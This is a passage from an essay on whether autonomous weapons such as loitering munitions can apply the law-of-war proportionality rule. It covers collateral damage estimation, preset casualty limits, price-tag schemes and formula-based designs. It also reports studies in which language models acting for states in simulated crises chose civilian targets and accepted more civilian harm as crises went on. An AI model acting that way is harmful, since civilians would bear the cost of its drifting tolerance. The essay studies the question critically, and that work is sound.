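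The missing unit therefore makes it impossible in principle for a program to derive the answer from measurements alone. It doesn't make it impossible to program an answer that somebody has supplied. (Whether forces should supply one in advance, as a preset harm limit, is a separate dispute.)

Programmers would then have to choose whose answer to use. Wagner retells a story about a high-ranking general who watched two hours of live video of a compound from an office on another continent. Insurgents were entering and leaving with their weapons in plain view, and there were civilians inside. The general ordered the compound destroyed, reasoning that the sight of the insurgents should have warned the civilians that it was now a legitimate target. Wagner finds this application of the law debatable at the very least, and asks whose analysis programmers should use if a senior general reasons this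 way.

Software would apply one view of what harm is excessive to every attack by every munition that carries it, including attacks in situations that nobody had in mind when writing it, whereas a human commander's view governs one attack. This could be an improvement if the view written into the software were more careful than the commander's.

### No agreed answers to learn from

Programmers may not need to write the answer down, because most modern recognition software learns from examples. To train a radar classifier, developers collect thousands of recordings, label each one "hostile radar" or "something else", and adjust the program until its output matches the labels. They then test it on new labelled recordings. The method works because people can check the labels independently of the program, by going to look at what was transmitting.

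Observation cannot settle whether civilian harm would be excessive. The computer scientist Venkatasubramanian (2019) argues that a system learning proportionality must rely on precise labels, which "almost cannot exist by design". The law is arguably vague on purpose, to leave room for context and expert judgement and to let people contest a decision afterwards, when a commander has to defend it. A statistical model may give uncertain answers, but its developers need definite examples to build it.

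Records of past strikes can show how many people died, which is useful for training software to estimate harm. But the rule depends on expected harm, so a death toll does not show whether a strike was excessive. The only way to label a strike as excessive is to ask someone. If six of ten officers call the strike beside the column excessive, a program that always follows the majority will contradict the other four, and its measured accuracy will depend on which officers did the labelling. Researchers have run experiments on how widely officers disagree.

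Venkatasubramanian fears that designers will settle for "illusory precision". Programmers would make arbitrary choices to get the system built, and its owners would describe it as proportionate. Nobody could question the system about those choices as a court can question a commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, similarly warns that the speed and scale of software that advises human planners could worsen the risks militaries already run when they turn proportionality into numbers.

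Autonomous weapons could also help people challenge a decision afterwards. Christof Heyns, a law professor at Pretoria who was otherwise critical of these weapons, told the ICRC's meeting that they would record their every move, which may help to establish the facts. A log showing that a munition estimated fifteen deaths and had a limit of twenty is in some ways easier to challenge than a general's recollection. But the munition would have to transmit the log before destroying itself, and a log from a learned model might show the model's output without showing how the model reached it.

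Venkatasubramanian was also writing before large language models came into general use. These models learn mostly from ordinary text, and they can read a description of the column and the radar and give a reasoned opinion on whether the strike would be excessive, even though nobody has labelled thousands of strikes to train them. The ICRC's 2014 remark about the technology of the time is therefore no longer a good reason to think that software cannot handle open-ended legal terms at all.

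A language model can be trained without labelled examples of excessive harm, but testing it still requires them. Weapons reviewers can measure how often a munition mistakes a weather radar for a military one. They cannot measure how often it misjudges whether harm is excessive if they have no agreed answers to compare its output with. They could test clear cases, such as two hundred refugees beside a radar that no longer matters, or one lorry driver beside a radar that an entire offensive depends on. A cautious program might then cancel in any case between these. It would give up many lawful strikes, but the proportionality rule does not oblige anyone to carry out a lawful strike.

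Without labels, nobody can now verify such a program across the whole range of cases. Better software alone would not solve this, because it would not produce the missing agreement. Verification would become possible if states agreed on how to judge enough cases.

### Judgement that belongs to people

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, which leaves the technical tasks to machines. It has since written that the rules on proportionality and precautions presuppose assessments that depend on context (ICRC, 2026). In 2019, a group of government experts in UN talks on autonomous weapons affirmed that human judgement is essential for using them lawfully.

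Cottier's *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* separates the two grounds for cancelling most clearly. It presented a draft resolution to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation, and the Assembly's legal committee adopted the draft unanimously in November 2022. The draft accepts that well-designed autonomous weapons could distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but states that proportionality "requires uniquely human judgement" because it depends on values and on interpreting the situation.

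This may be a claim that only people are able to weigh such things well. Asaro's statement about algorithms is of this kind. If so, it is a prediction about technology, and critics have been careful about how far they extend it. Amoroso reports the argument that standards such as the "reasonable military commander" are unsuitable for coding, but concedes that a machine might one day pass a legal version of the Turing test, in which an observer looking only at compliance with the law of war could not tell it from a human. In 2017, Amoroso expected this only in a very distant future.

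The claim may instead be about authority, that a person has to make the judgement even if a machine would reach the same result. Amoroso adds that even a machine that performed like a human would leave open who answers for its violations and whether letting a machine decide to kill is compatible with humanity and public conscience. Those two standards come from the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war dating from 1899. Asaro similarly reads the duty of precaution as implicitly requiring people to reason morally about each attack and to choose in a way they can take responsibility for.

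The claim about authority implies that the judgement cannot, in principle, be handed to a program, however good the program becomes. This conclusion rests on a view of what law or morality demands and has nothing to do with programming. Whether the law demands it is disputed. Sassòli agrees with the ICRC that the rules address only human beings, but he allows the people who plan an attack to be far from it in time and place. In his view, they must define the parameters by which the machine attacks, make sure it complies with them, and ensure it has the information to apply them.

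The claim about authority also applies more strongly to some outcomes of a cancelling function than to others. If the munition breaks off its attack because its software has detected people beside the radar, a machine has overruled an officer, but nobody dies. Few who object to machines deciding to kill would object to that. The objection applies when the software rates the harm as not excessive and the strike goes ahead, because a program's output has then replaced human judgement about the column, which no person knew was there. Adding a function that can only stop attacks is therefore easier to defend than relying on it as the sole safeguard. The ICRC likewise holds that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

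### Whether the standard should be subjective

Unlike most of these critics, Sassòli holds that the law on targeting requires no subjective value judgements. Military manuals and several authors describe the proportionality judgement as subjective, but he asks whether they are describing an unfortunate reality or saying how things ought to be. He would like states to agree on a formula, with indicators of what should and should not count, and human attackers to use it too. The need to program weapons might push states to clarify rules that now protect civilians only as far as the attacker's values allow.

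Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer, asked for an objective standard as early as 1979. According to Wagner, he did so because a subjective test lets attackers offer abusive justifications that are hard or impossible to disprove. The general who ordered the strike on the compound had a justification, and there was no formula to test it against. So the vagueness that Venkatasubramanian thinks may keep commanders open to challenge could equally protect them from it.

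Wagner grants that objectivity may have been desirable but finds no objective reference in the text. After decades of discussion, states still do not agree on what the rule's elements mean. That undermines Sassòli's proposal as a description of the law today, though not as a reform. A formula would also have drawbacks. If the enemy learned that attackers would accept ten deaths for a radar, it could keep eleven civilians next to each one. The law forbids this, but some forces would do it anyway. Attackers might also come to treat ten deaths as an allowance.

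Sassòli himself calls the practical difficulty "perhaps insurmountable", because the assessment has to be made case by case and situations vary infinitely. He is therefore close to the critics on whether anyone will build such a weapon soon, but he differs from them on the reason. He sees the obstacles as a lack of information, a lack of agreement and the work of modelling, all of which people could in theory overcome.

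### Less time and information than before launch

Much of this also applies to the decision to launch, but cancelling in flight raises further difficulties. The officer's staff may have had hours to study maps, consult a legal adviser and run a damage estimate, while a diving munition may have only seconds to pull out. The staff could also have chosen a smaller warhead or a different hour, whereas the munition can only strike, break off or wait.

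However, a loitering munition that detects the column early enough can keep circling until the people have moved on, so nobody has to decide whether fifteen deaths would be excessive. This works only while the munition has fuel and the radar stays where it is. The munition may also have a better view of the road than the staff had, which is the reason for letting it cancel.

But the munition has only one or two sensors pointed at the target, while the staff could combine satellite pictures, intercepted messages and reports from people on the ground. It could send its pictures back to headquarters, but jamming is likely near enemy air defences. Even a working link may be too slow if the column comes into view only during the dive.

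Indirect harm is the hardest to detect from the air. In the ICRC's view, such harm counts however distant or delayed it is, as long as it is reasonably foreseeable. Suppose an electrical substation stands 20 metres from the radar and powers the pumps that supply a nearby town with water. Fragments could wreck its transformer, and people in the town could fall ill weeks later from drinking dirty water. The munition's camera would show a metal box behind a fence, but not that the town's water supply depends on it.

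Before launch, the staff could have found the substation on a map of the power network and programmed the munition to stay away from it. But they may have decided not to because the town had a second supply, which another attack destroyed an hour after the launch. The same fragments would now do far more harm, and only someone following events across the whole area could know that. Wagner thinks that a weapon lacking important information would have to abort or ask a person, but here the camera picture would not show that any information was missing.

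## The case that excessive harm can be computed or limited in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons propose that software estimate how many people a strike would hurt and that a person decide before launch how much harm the target could justify. The estimate is the easier task, and few defenders think that a munition will soon be able to determine how many civilian lives a target such as a radar is worth. Some researchers design software that would also estimate the military advantage and compare it with the expected harm.

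### Estimating the harm

Armed forces have already automated part of the easier job, which is forecasting incidental harm. They use a set procedure called collateral damage estimation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) described their procedure in an instruction, and a 2026 Joint Chiefs training syllabus cites a July 2024 version of it. Analysts qualify in a course of about 40 hours.

The procedure consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that excessive compared with the expected advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

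To find out who is within range, analysts draw a circle around the target. Its radius combines the distance at which the warhead does harm with the distance by which it may miss. The miss distance comes from the weapon's inaccuracy and errors in the target's coordinates, which analysts combine by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that nine in ten weapons land within 6 metres of the aiming point and nine in ten target positions are correct to within 8 metres. The combined error is then √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

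Analysts work through as many as five levels. At the first, they draw a circle around the target, using a single radius that covers almost any conventional American weapon. If nothing civilian lies inside the circle, they rate the risk as low and stop. Otherwise they move to later levels, where they shrink the circle by restricting the attack, for example to guided weapons, or to a fuse that detonates the warhead inside a building or underground. They normally estimate a number of casualties only at the fifth level, using standard population densities for each kind of place or better local intelligence.

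An attack that analysts rate as low can still hurt people. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of a serious wound for someone standing in the open. In principle, a hundred people just outside the circle could suffer nearly ten serious wounds from such an attack.

Part of the procedure could give a munition an alternative to cancelling the attack. Tests have shown that most of a warhead's lethal effects go in the direction the weapon was travelling. If a munition detected the column of displaced people early enough, it could fly around and dive at the target with the column behind the munition, which would lower the expected harm while still attacking the target.

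Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes some of the software that American planners use. One set of algorithms repeatedly simulates a weapon's effects. Another program estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and can predict what kind of population lives there from the types of vehicles present. There is little doubt that a computer can do the arithmetic, but planners use these tools before launch.

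The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the estimates do not cover weapons that malfunction, fuel or ammunition that explodes after the strike, or civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as people walking down a street. They also call the estimates "perishable". A planner's estimate would omit the column that stops beside the radar after launch.

According to a footnote in the same instruction, which cites feedback from operations, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. If that still holds, a better way of telling that a radar belongs to the weather service would prevent more deaths than a better estimate of the harm around a correctly identified radar.

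The average accuracy of the estimates is also unclear. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American process, which might overestimate civilian casualties in some kinds of attack and underestimate them in others. A commander who has seen many estimates may learn to distrust certain ones, but a munition would apply the same bias in every strike until somebody corrected the program.

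In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) have no doubt that autonomous weapons could estimate civilian harm, but they point out that the American procedure for doing so mainly determines how senior the approving commander must be. That commander still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, so the estimate does not settle whether an attack is lawful.

### A limit fixed by the commander

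For years, American forces used a number called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value to limit civilian harm in advance. Political leaders or senior commanders set it for each operation, and an attack whose estimated civilian casualties exceeded it needed approval from higher up. The Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that without such a number, commanders don't have to discuss in advance how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous enough.

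A preset harm limit would revive that discussion, because somebody would have to enter a figure before the munition could fly. It would also be stricter than the cutoff value was. When an estimate exceeded the cutoff, a more senior officer could still approve the attack, whereas a munition out of radio contact would have to break off.

Schmitt and Thurnher describe how a person could set a maximum level of incidental harm for a type of target, such as a tank, and store it in the weapon. If nobody can change the figure afterwards, it has to be very conservative. They suggest that a limit of one civilian casualty per tank would generally be reasonable in an intense war. In a conflict so limited that destroying a tank did not justify any civilian casualties, the commander would not use the weapon.

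Staff could set a limit on civilian harm before each launch and change it by radio during the flight. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect that weapons will one day adjust their own limits, for instance by raising them when they detect a concentration of tanks, or by taking account of whether a tank is heading towards the front.

Letting the weapon raise its own limit on civilian harm is riskier than letting it lower that limit. If the software mistakes a row of lorries for tanks and raises the limit, more civilians may die, whereas the attacker loses a target if the software lowers the limit by mistake.

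In the example of the loitering munition and its radar, suppose the officer sets the limit at 2 expected civilian casualties. During the approach, the camera detects 3 people, each with a 0.4 chance of being killed or injured. The total is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is below the limit, so the munition strikes.

Now suppose the camera detects only half of the people present. On average, six people are then present when it detects three, so the true expected number of casualties is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and the munition should have cancelled the attack. The table shows how the decision depends on the detection rate when the camera detects three people.

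| Share of people the camera detects | People probably present | Expected casualties | Correct decision at a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1.2 | Strike |
| 75% | 4 | 1.6 | Strike |
| 60% | 5 | 2.0 | Strike, exactly at the limit |
| 50% | 6 | 2.4 | Cancel |

If designers know the detection rate, they can program the munition to estimate how many people are present by dividing its count by that rate. But the rate changes with the light, the dust, the angle of the dive and the shelter people have found. Researchers publish scores for detecting people in ordinary drone pictures, but an average over sunlit streets is a poor guide to the rate at a particular roadside at dusk. A commander would need the rate for the munition's own camera in conditions like those of the mission.

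Testers can demonstrate such a rate with relatively few trials if the trials are independent. If software detects 29 people in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of people in those conditions. Detecting 29 people in one lorry would be much weaker evidence, because a single sheet of canvas could hide them all.

Dividing by the detection rate also fails when the camera detects nobody, because the result is still zero. Suppose a covered lorry is parked beside the radar. The staff think it equally likely to be empty or to carry 12 displaced people, and the camera cannot tell which. If each passenger would have a 0.4 chance of harm, expected casualties are 0.5 × 12 × 0.4 = 2.4, although the munition's count is zero. The software would need to treat the lorry itself as a reason to doubt that count.

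Even when the count is right, a limit on expected casualties doesn't distinguish a small chance of many deaths from a larger chance of a few. A one-in-fifty chance of killing 60 people also comes to 1.2 expected casualties, so a munition would treat a small risk of hitting a crowded shelter the same as the risk to the three people beside the radar. Designers could add a second limit on the worst plausible outcome. Commanders would also have to consider how many weapons they send, because fifty munitions that each strike at 1.2 expected casualties would cause about 60 in total, even if none exceeded its limit.

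A strike that stays below the limit can still be unlawful, because attackers must also take feasible precautions to minimise harm. If the munition has fuel for another hour and the three people are walking away, it may have to wait, even though 1.2 is an acceptable figure. Schmitt and Thurnher apply a similar test to the choice of weapon. An attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if an available weapon under human control would cause less harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.

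None of these corrections accounts for changes in the radar's military value. If the radar has lost that value since launch, even 1.2 expected casualties may be excessive, and the camera would not show the change. Staff could send a new limit by radio. If they expect to lose contact, they could program the limit to fall over time, say from 2 to 1 after half an hour and to zero after an hour. With a limit of zero, the munition could still strike a radar standing alone in a field.

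### Price tags for classes of equipment

Zając (2023) starts with more cautious options. Commanders could use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or prohibit them from any attack likely to cause more than negligible harm. Zając thinks weapons under such restrictions could still transform war at sea and in the air. Commanders could also choose a particular target and decide how much harm destroying it would justify. The weapon would then estimate the harm and compare it with that limit.

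These decisions would need to expire after a period that depends on the target. In Zając's examples, a railway line important to the enemy's supplies will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a civilian building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

The more ambitious proposal applies to weapons that search for their own targets. Commanders would attach a "price tag" to each class of equipment in a given sector, stating how many civilian casualties they would accept for destroying, say, any tank there. They would review these limits every few days.

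Zając argues that this is possible because destroying a tank nearly always weakens the enemy to some extent. Destroying it may also bring a local advantage, for example if it is blocking a road needed for an offensive. A weapon cannot detect that added advantage and would count it as zero. It would therefore tend to underestimate the military advantage and cancel some attacks that a well-informed person could lawfully carry out.

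Zając allows that destroying a tank may bring no advantage if its crew has abandoned it or if the enemy is about to surrender. In the first case, the commander would have to account for how often the weapon mistakes abandoned equipment for working equipment. In the second, the commander would stop using the weapons on learning of the surrender, though a munition out of contact might still strike.

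Radars fit this scheme less well than tanks. Air-defence radars are expensive and an enemy has few of them, so destroying one has some military value on any day of the war. But in the example, the officer accepted 2 expected casualties because the strike would open a gap for an air raid. A single casualty limit for all radars in the sector could not account for the value of the raid, so it would have to be lower. If the limit were 1, the munition would cancel its attack on the radar with three people beside it.

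Wagner, who doubts that any formula can capture proportionality, argues that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając agrees that this value cannot be set before the war, but replies that in many cases it can be set an hour or several hours before the attack. Otherwise, nobody could lawfully fire artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. The reply is sound but limited, since a shell is in the air for a minute or two and a loitering munition for hours.

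The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that no exact figure exists, but thinks reasonable people can agree on clear cases. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank would nearly always be excessive, and killing one usually would not. The range in between is wide, so a limit that few people would dispute has to be near the low end. In practice, that means the one civilian per tank that Schmitt and Thurnher suggest.

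Amoroso fears that price tags would trivialise the assessment by turning it into arithmetic. They could not reflect differences between the civilians at risk, such as the presence of children, or indirect effects on services such as water and power. Zając rejects valuing some civilians' lives more than others, arguing that this is more likely to make certain groups seem like acceptable targets than to protect children. To address indirect effects, staff could store the locations of important installations and restrict strikes near them. Zając says that such installations rarely move. However, their importance can change during a flight. The substation, for example, would become more important if the town lost its second water supply.

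Zając compares the price tags to the formulas that doctors and ethicists write for rationing vaccines or treating casualties, which few people would want to replace with one doctor's intuition. The comparison supports deciding in advance, away from the pressure of the moment. Zając also notes that a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead might lower the estimate, consciously or not, to get it under the limit, and that software has no such motive. But a vaccine formula distributes a benefit among the people its authors serve, while the civilians beside a radar often belong to the enemy's population. The price tags could also reflect biases that Zając acknowledges in commanders, who tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their troops' lives above those of civilians.

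### Whether a limit applies the rule or replaces it

The proportionality rule applies to a particular attack in particular circumstances, but a stored limit on civilian harm is the same for every attack. Defenders of such limits reply that a person has still applied the rule, but did so earlier, when setting the limit. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law has never required precision. They cite the ICRC's commentary, which allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and relies on their common sense and good faith. In their view, an officer who chooses a reasonable figure has complied with the law.

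A low limit can also be defended because a weapon may be held to a stricter standard than the proportionality rule requires. If every strike below the limit is proportionate, a weapon that stays below it cannot break the rule, however crude the number is. Such a limit could even meet the standard of the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who holds that attackers should refrain unless an attack is clearly proportionate.

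That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the staff think that destroying the radar would justify up to 4 casualties if the raid goes ahead, and none if headquarters calls it off. Only a limit of zero is safe in both cases. With any higher limit, the officer is relying on the raid going ahead. The same problem arises with any target that might lose all its military value during the flight.

Under the law, an officer who has good reason to expect the raid may launch the munition with a limit of 2. Up to that point, the limit is an application of the proportionality rule.

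After launch, this reasoning covers only half of what the duty to cancel requires, because the munition can check whether the harm has grown but not whether the advantage has shrunk. If headquarters calls off the raid while the radio is jammed, nobody knows both that the radar no longer matters and that three people are beside it, so it may never become apparent that the attack is excessive. The officer might well have broken no rule, but the strike would still do harm that no advantage justified. A limit above zero is therefore much easier to defend for a short flight, or where staff can reach the munition, than for a long flight out of contact.

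### Software that does the weighing

In the 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early design that he called an ethical governor, a software component between the part of a robot that plans an attack and the part that fires. It compares each planned attack with stored rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that breaks one of them. When civilians are at risk, it searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination whose expected harm is acceptable given the importance of the target, and prevents the robot from firing if there is none.

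The difficult part is deciding what counts as "acceptable". According to Zając, Arkin used a five-by-four grid to relate harm to advantage. J. D. Wright, who writes on collateral damage, proposed a simpler grid that rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Under Wright's grid, marginal harm for a substantial advantage is proportionate, and substantial harm for a marginal advantage is excessive. If both are moderate, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a campaign against insurgents. Zając thinks that such grids improve on the legal text alone but are still vague, because officers will argue about what "moderate" means instead of what "excessive" means.

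Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, replace the grid with a formula. Their hypothetical system covers the whole process of choosing and attacking targets. It first lists the available decisions, each of which combines a target, a weapon and a way of using it. For each decision, it predicts the possible results and their probabilities. It then scores every result for incidental harm (IH) and military advantage (MA), and uses the probabilities to calculate an expected score for each. A decision is lawful if

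IH ÷ MA ≤ *p*,

where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. Other modules check weapons treaties, the commander's goals and the duty to minimise harm. The system ranks whatever decisions remain by their military advantage.

Kwik and colleagues note that a guided missile might carry only the proportionality test, and that attackers have to repeat the tests for as long as they can still undo the decision. For the loitering munition, that means until it can no longer pull out of its dive. If the expected harm doubles because more people have arrived, the ratio doubles too, and the munition breaks off the attack if the ratio exceeds *p*.

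Machine learning would produce the scores. People would rate many possible results for each value at stake, such as civilian life or military advantage, and the software would learn to predict their ratings. This partly answers the objection that nobody can label past strikes as excessive or not, because the raters would answer narrower questions, such as how much a given result helps the attacker, and might agree on those more often. But somebody still has to choose *p*, and Kwik and colleagues do not propose a value.

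The result of dividing one score by another also depends on how the rating scales are built. Suppose that the limit *p* is 0.3 and that a strike scores 2 for harm and 8 for advantage. The ratio is 0.25, so the strike is lawful. If the scales had started at one instead of zero, the same strike would score 3 and 9. The ratio would be 0.33 and the strike unlawful, even though the raters' judgments were the same. Developers can avoid this by fixing zero at no harm and no advantage. They would also have to ensure that a score of 8 means twice as much advantage as a score of 4, which would be difficult for an officer to certify.

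If a constant *p* allows one death for a certain advantage, it also allows a hundred for an advantage a hundred times as great. Some lawyers accept that, but the ICRC has suggested that extensive civilian losses are never acceptable. Vestner says the ICRC's view has met heavy criticism. A formula with a constant *p* is consistent with the critics' position, though adding a ceiling on casualties would bring it in line with the ICRC's.

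Under the formula for minimising harm, the system chooses the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. For example, an immediate strike might score 2 for harm and 10 for advantage, while waiting ten minutes would reduce the scores to 1 and 4.5. The ratios are 0.20 and 0.22, so the system strikes at once and does twice the harm it would have done by waiting. Kwik and colleagues could reply that the law does not require precautions that sacrifice too much military advantage, but whether waiting would do so here is open to dispute. The formula also cannot score cancelling, which brings no harm and no advantage, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Programmers would have to make cancelling the default whenever no strike passes the tests.

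In the design by Kwik and colleagues, the system applies the legal tests as explicit rules, while neural networks may supply the predictions and scores. They consider this acceptable because the law sets no rigid standard for how a commander assesses harm or advantage. An investigator could then read in the log that a ratio of 0.25 was below the permitted 0.30, but might not be able to find out why the network gave the radar a score of 8, which most people would want to know. The design shows that a programmer can write the rule down, but Kwik and colleagues do not claim that anyone could build the parts that supply its numbers.

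Vestner describes a related model by Zurek and colleagues that breaks harm and advantage into more parts. Harm includes deaths, physical and mental injuries, and damage to civilian objects. Advantage includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy's activities and the safety of the attacker's own forces. Lawyers disagree about the last item, which Schmitt and Thurnher place under precautions, not military advantage. A programmer has to either count it as advantage or leave it out, and either choice applies one side's view to every attack. Vestner expects choices of this kind to make the law itself more objective as armed forces use more AI. Sassòli hopes states will make the law more objective by agreement, but here the change could come through software that few people outside an army ever see.

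### Tests of current models

Large language models could also supply the judgements for such a system. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios taken from wars since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, and experts in military law annotated each scenario twice. The legal part of the test covers human shields, cultural sites, proportionality, and military targets beside protected ones. It measures how often a model mentions the applicable rules and how often its recommendation complies with them.

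The leading closed models largely complied with the law, but small models designed for limited hardware broke it at rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models by storing each internal number in four bits. Models that reasoned step by step before answering committed fewer violations.

These results matter for a munition because small, compressed models are the ones that would fit on board. A munition would have time for step-by-step reasoning while circling, but hardly in the last three seconds of a dive. Small models are improving quickly, so the 70% figure from early 2026 is not a lasting limit. The legal score covers several rules at once, so it does not show how well the models judge excessive harm specifically. A model could also score perfectly by always recommending holding fire, which would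 be lawful for a cancelling function but would make the model useless as a planner.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for states in 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three models are now well behind the best. Each chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, and the average simulated casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

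Drinkall does not claim to know the right answer in each case, so the study cannot show how often the models misjudged proportionality. It does show that choosing a model can mean choosing how much civilian harm to accept, and that a model's tolerance for harm can drift during a conflict. A preset limit would help with the drift if it were stored outside the model, where the model could not change it. In both studies the models worked from written descriptions, so the results do not show whether a camera can count the people beside a radar.

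Zając wrote in 2023 that software could not judge excessiveness without human-level intelligence and a general understanding of the world. That reasonably described the software of the time, but it is a weak argument against today's models, which can complete many tasks that would take a skilled professional a day.

Better models do not affect the claim that a person must make the judgement, and they still need current information. With the radio jammed, a model on board the munition could at most estimate more carefully how likely the radar's value was to have changed since launch. At headquarters, the same model could track the raid, the other munitions and the state of the town's water supply, and alert the staff when the radar was no longer worth any civilian harm, but someone would still need a way to relay this to the munition.

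## The argument that soldiers also rely on prior assessments

A munition that has lost radio contact cannot find out that headquarters has called off the raid its strike would have supported. Soldiers are often no better informed. A gunner shells a map reference, or a pilot bombs a building, because someone who knows more has decided that the target is worth attacking, and few lawyers object. If people may attack on the strength of a prior assessment, it seems inconsistent to demand more of a machine. In steps, the argument is:

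1. The people who carry out attacks often cannot judge the overall military advantage.
2. The law allows them to rely on their superiors' assessment of it.
3. An autonomous weapon takes the place of the people who carry out the attack.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore does not have to reassess proportionality during its flight.

If this is right, the munition in the column case may strike the radar beside the displaced people, because the officer's staff found the attack lawful before launch.

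Zając comes closest to making this argument explicitly. He quotes Homayounnejad, who writes on the law of autonomous weapons, for the view that small-unit commanders and individual soldiers should not halt an attack on their own initiative unless the harm is "extreme or unconscionable". Homayounnejad's reason is that nobody has briefed them on the target's value in the wider plan or on how that value is changing. If that is true of human pilots, Zając writes, it is also true of autonomous weapons. But the weapon Zając describes still estimates, while in flight, the harm to civilians and compares it with a limit set by a commander, so he does not accept the fourth step as it stands.

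Other writers accept some steps of the argument but reject its conclusion. Jensen stresses that attackers often have not seen the target or checked the intelligence, but still argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack. Sassòli allows planners to be far from the attack, but still wants people to keep the weapon updated on the military advantage.

### What soldiers know about military advantage

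The premise that soldiers have limited knowledge is the best supported. Zając contrasts the staffs who plan large operations with sergeants, pilots and tank commanders, whose reasons for attacking are usually simple. They destroy a tank because they fear it will kill them, because their side will win if it destroys more tanks than it loses, or because an $80,000 missile is a good trade for a tank worth several million. When they attack a tank surrounded by human shields, it is almost never because they have worked out that its loss will set off a chain of events that wins the battle, which even top generals can rarely predict.

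Commanders depend on others too, since analysts or software usually supply their estimates of harm. Zając concludes that a proportionality judgement is no less valid when different people perform its parts. Otherwise lawyers and ethicists could not judge any case, since few of them could estimate the effects of a bomb.

However, not every attack is part of a wider plan. Zając says that soldiers without instructions make simpler estimates from what is happening around them, and sometimes no other information is available. He retells a case from Gary Solis, a writer on the law of war. An American captain was under fire and had two wounded soldiers to evacuate. After trying other ways to get the occupants out of a building, the captain fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. Both died, probably along with some Taliban fighters.

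If the safety of one's own troops counts as military advantage, the captain understood the advantage here at least as well as any headquarters did. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that a state must weigh its soldiers' lives roughly equally with those of enemy civilians, which would allow this attack. Zając notes that, on that view, the presence of two mothers with two children each would have ruled it out. Whatever the right answer, the person who carried out the attack made the whole judgement.

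The premise is therefore accurate only with the qualifier "often". It applies to a strike that is part of a coordinated operation, as strikes on air-defence radars usually are.

### A pilot above the clouds

In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), which gives only its author's views, Merel Ekelhof describes a routine mission in which a pilot relies on other people for almost everything. Ekelhof's research draws on military exercises, war games, and interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

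An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aiming points, the recommended weapons and an estimate of incidental harm. The expected harm is low if the pilot follows the planned measures for limiting it. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target.

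The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer indicates when to release them, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite navigation. The pilot typically doesn't see the compound or its surroundings. Because the expected harm is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission before striking. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

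Pilots who attack targets that turn up during a flight may know even less. According to Ekelhof, they receive only the information they need to strike effectively, so they may not know what kind of target they are attacking or why.

This is good evidence that armed forces rely on prior assessments all the time. It is also a difficulty for the ICRC's statement that commanders and combatants must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute". If everyone who executes an attack had to do this personally, the F-16 mission would be unlawful, along with much of modern air warfare. The statement is easier to accept if a pilot can satisfy it by relying on an approval that there is good reason to trust.

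A critic might answer that soldiers' reliance on prior assessments is too lax. Article 36 holds that people who press a fire button when a computer prompts them, without being aware of what is going on, do not exercise human control in any real sense. Ekelhof contrasts this with the view that the pilot anticipates the effect of a particular weapon on a known target. Because many people share the critical decisions, Ekelhof would rather ask whether the armed force as a whole controls them. Ekelhof does not conclude that a machine may skip reassessment.

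The mission is also easy. The compound cannot move, the staff assessed that specific compound, and they expected little harm. Only the weather prevents the pilot from looking, and on a clear night the pilot might notice a crowd in the yard.

### Junior soldiers and the drafters of Article 57

Armies may do things that the law merely tolerates, so the mission alone does not show that the law accepts soldiers' reliance on prior assessments. Whether the law accepts it depends partly on whom Article 57 addresses, a question that worried several delegations at the drafting conference.

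In records that Jensen quotes, Switzerland complained that the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" were ambiguous and might burden junior personnel with a responsibility that belonged to higher ranks. The Swiss delegation said it would interpret the obligations as binding only the high commands. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden expressed similar concerns.

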